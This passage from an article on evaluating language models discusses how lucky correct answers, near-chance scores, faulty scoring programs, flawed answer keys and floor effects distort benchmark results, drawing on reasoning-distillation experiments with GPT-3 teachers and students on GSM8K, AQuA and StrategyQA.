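| Could Schubert (born 1797) have attended? | Yes | No |

Random guessing gets all four right one time in 16. The set is imperfect because a model may know that Mozart wrote *The Magic Flute* and answer "yes" without considering any dates, but no single name reveals the answer.

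*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) used 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one solvable version and one impossible one. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The solvable version gives a gauge reading that matches this lift, while the impossible version gives a reading of 2.84 mm downwards. The model had to finish with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn it that a problem might be flawed.

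Of the 14 models, three rejected all 30 impossible problems and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only 2. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10, but testing it on the solvable versions too helped show that these correct rejections were lucky. It also rejected 14 solvable problems, and the only reason it gave for any rejection was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

The answer format can hide good reasoning as well as bad. Three of the most recent models together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. In 11 of these, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported "solved". Yang and Wang later retested four models, replacing the answer "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer solvable ones.

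### One prompt, two hidden worlds

All these tests infer luck from a model's performance on other questions. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) designed prompts so that some correct answers would be lucky. Each prompt left out a fact that decided the answer, and the model could look up that fact with a single request.

A simplified version of the task has a table of job candidates who must be both certified and available. Ann has "yes" in both columns. Ben is certified, but his availability is marked as not supplied. Everyone else has at least one "no". The model must name the one candidate who qualifies, or say that the answer isn't established. The right answer is Ann if Ben is unavailable, and "not established" if he is available, because two people then qualify. The prompt is the same in both cases. It states that a missing value means unknown, not "no", and gives the location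 to look up.

A model that answers "Ann" without checking the missing fact is right under one possible value of that fact and wrong under the other, and nothing it has read shows which value is true. An evaluator can therefore identify an unsupported answer without the answer key or the trace, by trying each possible value and seeing whether the correct answer changes.

Bronder gave 64 such cases to Qwen3-32B. The model looked up the missing fact in 41, declined to name anyone in 2, and named a candidate without support in the other 21. Of those 21 answers, 10 were wrong and 11 were right by accident, close to the expected even split. Final-answer accuracy was 54 out of 64, or 84%, but only 43 answers, or 67%, were supported by the evidence.

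Bronder then added an automatic rule that supplied the missing fact whenever the model gave an unsupported answer. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 lucky ones, which now had support. A rule triggered only by wrong answers would have needed the answer key and would have left the 11 lucky answers unsupported.

A larger experiment used 512 responses to 256 new prompts, and 33 of the responses contained unsupported answers. Bronder continued each of those 33 conversations in three ways. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the new message contained evidence against it, and kept the answer in all 33 when the evidence supported it. When the message had the same format but no information, the model changed none of its answers, so an extra turn alone did not cause the withdrawals.

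Starting again from the beginning often gave a different result. Bronder ran each prompt with two random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. Of the 31 prompts that produced the 33 unsupported answers, 29 did so with only one of the two seeds. Repeating the question would often have shown that the model didn't always answer without looking. This kind of luck varies from one response to the next, so a test that gives each question one attempt can't detect it.

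The results come from small artificial tables and one setup of one model. Gemma 4, a Google model of similar size, looked up the missing fact in all 512 of its responses. The design also requires a prompt that lacks information needed for the answer, whereas a GSM8K problem contains everything needed to solve it. An evaluator could approximate the design by deleting a number from the problem. If the pencil problem no longer states how many pencils are in a box, it can't be solved, so a model that still answers 20 has either guessed or remembered the answer.

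## What a teacher near chance says about the benchmark

Repeating or changing a question is useful when a model gives enough correct answers to examine. When its accuracy is near chance, researchers often conclude that the benchmark is too hard for it. Ho and colleagues concluded this about their student models on GSM8K and AQuA, partly because their teacher model also struggled.

### The teacher and its students

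The teacher was text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Ho and colleagues prompted it twice for each question, first for the reasoning and then for the final answer. Their main students were three smaller GPT-3 models, which they trained through OpenAI's paid service. The whole project cost $1,981 in fees.

| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA |
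|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | about 0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Teacher, 175 billion parameters | 40.3% | 34.3% | 53.6% |
| Student, 0.3 billion, trained on traces | 3.1% | 23.6% | 52.6% |
| Student, 1.3 billion, trained on traces | 4.7% | 19.7% | 52.7% |
| Student, 6.7 billion, trained on traces | 6.8% | 24.0% | 55.0% |
| Student, 6.7 billion, trained on bare answers | 6.1% | 15.4% | 65.2% |

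The students did much better on some of the nine other datasets in the study. One of these asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't turned it over. The largest student got 98.7% on it and the teacher 92.7%. Another asks who holds which object after a series of swaps, and the student got 64.4% on it and the teacher 50.2%. Small models could therefore learn some kinds of multi-step reasoning from the teacher's traces, so their failure on GSM8K, AQuA and StrategyQA needs a separate explanation.

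Ho and colleagues argue that the two datasets were too difficult, noting that even the teacher scored below 50% on both. The questions were hard for the teacher, but chance is well below 50% on both datasets, and the teacher did much better than guessing. It solved 531 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, where a blind guesser would get about 13. Its 87 correct answers on AQuA are more than five standard deviations above uniform guessing.

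The teacher was near chance only on StrategyQA, where it answered 368 of 687 questions correctly (53.6%). That is almost two standard deviations above 50%, but always answering "no" would have scored about 53%.

### Two lucky answers and a pattern

Ho and colleagues print two examples to support the claim that the students' correct answers were mostly lucky. In the GSM8K problem, Zaid earns $6,000 a month. He spends a quarter of it on rent and a third on fuel, gives half of the rest to charity, and then gives $200 to his daughter and $700 to his wife, which leaves him $350. The student put the rent at $300 and the fuel at $150, and wrote that this left $3,000. It halved that for charity, then doubled the daughter's $200 to $400 and halved the wife's $700 to $350, the number in the answer key.

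In the AQuA problem, someone takes 20 marbles from a bag of white marbles, paints them black and puts them back. A second handful of 20 contains one black marble, or 5%. If the whole bag has the same proportion, it holds 400 marbles, which is option D. The student described drawing ten white and ten black marbles, then five of each, stopped mid-sentence and answered D.

Both answers are clearly lucky, but two examples can't show what usually happens. Ho and colleagues also report that the largest student occasionally reasoned meaningfully on AQuA. That student gave only 61 correct answers on AQuA and 89 on GSM8K, so reading and classifying all of them would have been practical.

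Other examples show the opposite problem, in which a mostly sound method ends in a wrong answer. In one GSM8K question, the first of four dogs weighs 10 pounds, the second twice as much, the third a quarter as much as the second, and the fourth 44 times as much as the third. A student correctly gave the second dog 20 pounds, but then wrote that a quarter of 20 is 2 and that 44 times 2 is 44. It chose the right operation every time but made two arithmetic errors, so it scored zero, as a nonsensical answer would have. Ho and colleagues consider such errors a major reason for the low GSM8K scores, so those scores partly measure calculation.

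They also found that, on each dataset, the teacher and the models trained or prompted in other ways did better on the questions that the trace-trained students got right than on those the students got wrong. If every correct answer were an independent guess, one model's success would not help predict another's.

But shared answering habits can produce the same pattern. Suppose two models ignore the StrategyQA questions and each answers "no" at random 80% of the time. Both score about 52%. The second is right 69% of the time when the first is right, but only 33% of the time when the first is wrong, because both do well on questions whose answer is "no". A shared preference for one letter would have a similar effect on AQuA.

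Comparing the models separately on questions with the same correct answer would remove this effect. Ho and colleagues give no figures for the pattern, so it is unclear how much of the pattern would remain. GSM8K questions have no answer options, so the students can't favor one. They may really have solved some of the easiest problems, or they may have reached the answers by the same crude combination of numbers.

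### Other reasons for a score near chance

A model will score near chance if every question is too hard for it. Several other problems have the same result, so a near-chance score does not by itself show that the questions are too hard.

Ho and colleagues at first limited responses to 128 tokens and later raised the limit to 1,024 for the students and 2,048 for the teacher's reasoning. The table shows how many responses were complete under each limit. The teacher's accuracies in the table differ slightly from those in the main results.

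| Model and dataset | Complete, short limit | Accuracy, short limit | Complete, long limit | Accuracy, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3-billion student, AQuA | 45.7% | 16.5% | 100.0% | 23.6% |
| 6.7-billion student, StrategyQA | 84.3% | 47.2% | 99.7% | 55.0% |
| Teacher, AQuA | 44.0% | 29.6% | 96.4% | 34.8% |
| Teacher, StrategyQA | 71.6% | 53.4% | 99.7% | 53.0% |

With the longer output limit, the smallest student's correct AQuA answers rose from 42 to 60. Both scores are within the usual range for uniform guessing, so the longer limit corrected the measurement but gave no evidence of reasoning. The teacher's StrategyQA score hardly changed when nearly all of its responses were complete, so unfinished responses don't explain that score.

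The short limit may also have affected what the students learned. They trained on teacher traces of at most 128 tokens, and more than half of the teacher's AQuA traces were incomplete at that length. The marble solution that stops mid-sentence and then gives a letter probably imitates such a trace. But training on traces of up to 512 tokens didn't help. The three students then scored between 15.4% and 18.9% on AQuA.

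A model can score near chance because the scoring program misreads its answers. If a model is right on 40% of AQuA questions but the program can read only half of its answers, the model will score about 20%, like a uniform guesser. A program can also find an answer where there is none. Ho and colleagues print an example from CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. The question is where one would find a landing, and the response breaks off before reaching an answer. The recorded answer is A, probably because the text begins with "A landing". Stray letters like this one are right about as often as guesses.

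*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared scoring programs with four human readers on 1,000 multiple-choice responses from eight small models. Programs that search for fixed patterns agreed almost perfectly with the readers (a kappa of 0.98) when the prompt required a set answer format, but agreement fell to 0.84 when the models reasoned first. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge test, these programs found no answer in 8.2% of the responses with reasoning. The figure was 11.3% for science and mathematics questions.

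Language models trained to extract answers agreed better with the readers, but they sometimes supplied an answer themselves. Molfese and colleagues gave two of these extractors responses that contained no definite answer. When the better one chose an option anyway, its choice was correct 68% to 90% of the time, depending on the test and the wording. It was evidently answering the question itself, and an extractor like this could raise a guessing model's score well above chance.

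Open-ended answers are also hard to score. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses to mathematics problems that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two judge models agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct, and human readers confirmed 199 of 200 sampled from that group. The checker most often failed on answers that contained ordinary words, followed by those with different formatting or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Reading a few dozen of the responses marked wrong usually exposes a problem this large.

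An unfamiliar format may lead a model to attach the wrong letter to an answer it knows. Some responses that Molfese and colleagues examined gave one option's letter with another option's text. Evaluators can check for this by testing the model on easy questions in the same format.

In Ho and colleagues' experiments, a 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 20.2% on CommonsenseQA before any training, almost exactly the chance level, and 76.2% after training on 9,741 questions with bare answers. The first score therefore didn't mean that the questions were beyond a model of this size, although the training may have taught it some facts as well as the format. AQuA also has five lettered options, but the model scored only 15.4% on it after similar training on 10,000 of its questions. Since the model could learn to use five letters on CommonsenseQA, the format is unlikely to explain its failure on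 AQuA.

**Faulty questions and answer keys.** In *MathQA*, Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) reported many faults they found in AQuA while preparing a cleaner version. Some writers had changed the numbers in an existing problem without updating the solution, which left a wrong answer. Of the 97,467 training questions, 17,294 were duplicates and 6,643 could be solved only by using the options. The 254 validation questions had no duplicates, and only 8 required the options. If the test set is about as clean as the validation set, faults probably lowered the test scores less than they damaged the training data. A wrong key in the training data makes the filter discard sound traces and keep any trace that reaches that wrong answer.

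Wrong answer keys can't explain the teacher's score on StrategyQA. Geva and colleagues had experts review 100 of the answers, and the experts agreed with 94, disagreed with 2, and found the other 4 ambiguous or impossible to settle. Human solvers get 87%. About 45% of the answers would have to be wrong to lower the score of a solver that accurate to the teacher's 53.6%.

**An average near chance can come from very high and very low scores.** In *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models*, Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) trained small models on one language and then on English. They tested whether the models preferred the grammatical sentence in each pair. The models that started with Russian averaged 52.8% over 12 kinds of grammar, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But their scores on the individual kinds ranged from 32.8% to 72.7%, and guessing would almost never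 produce such extremes with 1,000 pairs of each kind. On some narrower sets of pairs, models scored 0% or 100%.

One reviewer objected that results so near chance could show little. Oba and colleagues replied that a model may start by consistently preferring the wrong sentence, so a rise from near 0% to 50% would be an improvement. A near-chance score on StrategyQA could also combine questions a model consistently gets wrong with others it consistently gets right. StrategyQA's creators kept only questions that misled enough of their own models, and another model with the same associations would show this pattern. Breaking the score down by topic and by correct answer would reveal it, but Ho and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

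A student may do badly because it imitates bad reasoning, even if it could have answered the questions in another way. This seems to have happened on StrategyQA. The largest student scored 65.2% after training on answers alone, almost 12 points above a teacher 26 times its size. When trained on the teacher's traces, it scored 55.0%, close to the teacher's own score. The student trained on answers may have relied on associations instead of reasoning, but the questions evidently contained something it could use.

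Ho and colleagues noticed that the students' mistakes on StrategyQA often resembled the teacher's. The models recalled relevant facts but couldn't combine them into an answer. One question, whose correct answer is "yes", asks whether frost is common during some college graduation ceremonies. A student defined the ceremony, defined frost, and then answered "no" without considering when or where the ceremonies take place.

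The student trained on bare answers also had data for all 1,603 training questions, while the filter left traces for only a little over half of them. When Ho and colleagues sampled eight traces per question, the student reached 58.2%, still 7 points below the version trained on bare answers, so the amount of data explains at most part of the gap.

After these checks, "too hard" is still a good explanation for the students' AQuA scores, and a reasonable one for their GSM8K scores if the difficulty includes arithmetic. StrategyQA may be too hard for the teacher, but that is a poor explanation for the students' scores, since one student did much better without the traces.

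### Why a hard test can't tell weak models apart

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak and very weak models get the same score. The three students trained on traces provide an example. The largest has more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. On Date Understanding, a multiple-choice test about working out dates, their scores rose with size, from 17.1% to 38.7% to 60.4%. But on StrategyQA they scored 52.6%, 52.7% and 55.0%, and on AQuA the smallest student did better than the middle one.

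Item response theory can measure how much a question reveals about a model's ability. In the three-parameter model, P is the probability of a correct answer, and it rises with ability from the guessing floor, c. The question's information is the square of the slope of that curve, divided by the variance of a single result, which is P × Q, where Q = 1 − P. The slope is a × Q × (P − c)/(1 − c), so the information is

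I = a² × (Q/P) × ((P − c)/(1 − c))².

Information adds up over questions. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

Suppose a question has discrimination a = 1 and a model's ability is two units below the question's difficulty. If the answer can't be guessed, P is 0.12 and the information is 0.105. For a yes/no question with a floor of 0.5, P is 0.56 and the information is 0.011, about a ninth as much. The next table gives the same calculation for other levels of ability.

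| Ability compared with difficulty | No guessing | Five options | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units above | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| Equal | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2 units below | 0.105 | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| 4 units below | 0.0177 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |

Guessing makes a benchmark less informative. It flattens the curve, because a model that can't solve a yes/no question will still get it right half the time on average. It also adds noise, because luck makes a weak model's results vary more.

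Two models whose abilities are two and four units below the difficulty of every question would be expected to score 56.0% and 50.9% on 687 yes/no questions, the length of Ho and colleagues' StrategyQA test. That difference is less than two standard errors. If the answers couldn't be guessed, the models would be expected to score 11.9% and 1.8%, more than seven standard errors apart.

This helps explain why GSM8K could still separate the students despite their low scores. The smallest and largest students scored 3.1% and 6.8%, which are about four standard errors apart. A test on which every model fails more than 90% of the questions can be more informative than one on which every model gets half right.

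Using easier questions improves the estimate of a weak model's ability more than adding hard ones. To estimate a model's ability with a standard error of half a unit, an evaluator would need about 360 yes/no questions that are two units above its ability, but only 48 that match it. These figures assume that all the questions are equally difficult. Real tests mix difficulties, and most of the information about a weak model comes from the easiest questions.

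### Lucky traces in the training data

A near-chance teacher does more harm when its answers become training data. Ho and colleagues' filter checks only the final answer, so it helps less when guesses often succeed. If the teacher either knows an answer or guesses uniformly, it knew about 7% of the StrategyQA answers. The filter would keep those and about half of the guesses, so about 87% of the kept traces would end in a lucky guess. That share would be higher if the teacher mostly guessed "no".

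The same filter works much better on GSM8K than on AQuA. If 1% of the teacher's guesses succeed on GSM8K, the filter raises the share of answers the teacher knew from 40% to 98%. On AQuA, it raises the share from 18% to 52%. These figures are estimates, and a trace can contain errors even when the teacher knew the answer.

On StrategyQA's 1,603 training questions, a teacher with 53.6% accuracy would supply about 860 traces that pass the filter, roughly 740 of them lucky. In those lucky traces, the teacher may have recalled correct facts and guessed only the conclusion. The student would then learn useful facts along with the habit of drawing unsupported conclusions.

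Sampling several traces per question lets in more questions that the teacher can't solve. If the teacher guesses eight times on a yes/no question, at least one trace will pass the filter 99.6% of the time. The extra traces still raised the students' StrategyQA scores by 3 to 5 points, so lucky traces didn't cancel out the benefit of more data.

Ho and colleagues checked the filtered traces on Date Understanding, whose questions have five or six options. The teacher answered 170 of the 258 training questions correctly. The researchers read those 170 traces and removed any with a wrong step or an irrelevant, misleading step. This left 123, so 27.6% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

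They compare this rate with the 17.1% accuracy of random guessing, but 17.1% is the share of all guesses that succeed, while 27.6% is the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning. If a teacher either knew the answer or guessed uniformly, between 7% and 11% of its correct answers would be lucky, depending on whether the estimate uses its accuracy on the test questions or the training questions. The observed rate is well above that, with a 95% Wilson interval of 21% to 35%.

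Answer options can lead a solver from faulty reasoning to the correct answer without blind guessing, which may explain part of the difference. In one question, Jane was born on the last day of February 2000, today is her 16th birthday, and the solver must find the date a month ago. Both 2000 and 2016 are leap years, so today is February 29 and the answer is January 29, option C. A student overlooked the leap years and calculated January 28. That date wasn't an option, so the student chose C, the closest one. Ho and colleagues present this as an example of correct output.

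They then tested whether removing the flawed traces would help. They trained students on all 170 traces, on the 123 clean ones, and on 123 drawn at random from the 170. The table shows how many of the 111 test questions the students answered correctly.

| Training traces | 0.3-billion student | 1.3-billion student | 6.7-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 with correct answers | 19 | 43 | 67 |
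| 123 clean traces | 19 | 32 | 61 |
| 123 drawn at random from the 170 | 19 | 21 | 56 |

Training on clean traces worked better than training on the same number of unchecked ones, but training on the full set worked best, even though more than a quarter of its traces were flawed. Ho and colleagues see a trade-off between the quality and quantity of training data. The smallest student model stayed at chance throughout, so we can't tell from its results whether cleaning matters.

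The evidence for this trade-off is weak. With 111 test questions, even the differences of 11 correct answers are less than two standard errors. The experiment also measured only final-answer accuracy. Uesato and colleagues found that training on solutions selected only for correct final answers gave about the same accuracy as imitating human solutions, but with more flawed reasoning behind the correct answers. Training on the full set of 170 traces could also have made the students' reasoning worse in this way without lowering their scores.

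The result also doesn't show that filtering by final answer is good enough on StrategyQA. On Date Understanding, cleaning removed 47 of 170 traces. On StrategyQA, removing all the lucky traces would take out about 745 of 860, leaving only about 115 to train on. A stronger teacher would be a better solution. Ho and colleagues found that students generally improved when they learned from a better version of GPT-3.

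### Leaving out tests and questions

Researchers who train small models now often choose their benchmarks to avoid floor effects. Alrashed and Orabona, whose models had 1.46 billion parameters, followed a recipe from FineWeb-2, a large multilingual collection of web text. The recipe selects tests on which models beat random guessing and whose scores rise fairly steadily during training, contain little noise, and rank the models consistently.

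This makes sense for comparing training data, which was their purpose. If every model is guessing on a test, including it in the average adds noise and shrinks the real differences between models. But the average then leaves out abilities that all the models lack, so it can't describe their overall ability. The selection can also favor tests on which the models were lucky, unless researchers choose the tests using models other than the ones they want to compare. And a test that is useless for a small model may suit a larger one, as GSM8K did a few years later.

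A similar selection happens within training that rewards correct final answers. In Xu and colleagues' method, a model answers each question eight times and learns from it only if some attempts are marked right and others wrong. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct attempt on about half of the questions, while judge models found none on only 35%. The checker's errors had made many questions look too hard, so the model learned nothing from them. Adding a small model to detect wrongly rejected answers raised the trained models' accuracy by up to 10%.

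Xu and colleagues also point out that researchers often exclude questions with hard-to-check answers from both training and testing. They built a benchmark of these questions, and models trained only on easily checked answers did poorly on it.

Yes/no questions have the opposite problem in this kind of training. A model that guesses eight times will almost always be right on some attempts and wrong on others, so a question it can't solve looks useful. Training then reinforces whichever traces happened to end in the right word. Selecting hard questions by success rate would also fail. Xu and colleagues selected mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in at most 20% of its attempts, which is a reasonable sign of difficulty when answers are hard to guess. But random guessing on a yes/no question is right half the time, so a 20% success rate over many attempts would mean that the question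 misleads the model or that the answer key is wrong.
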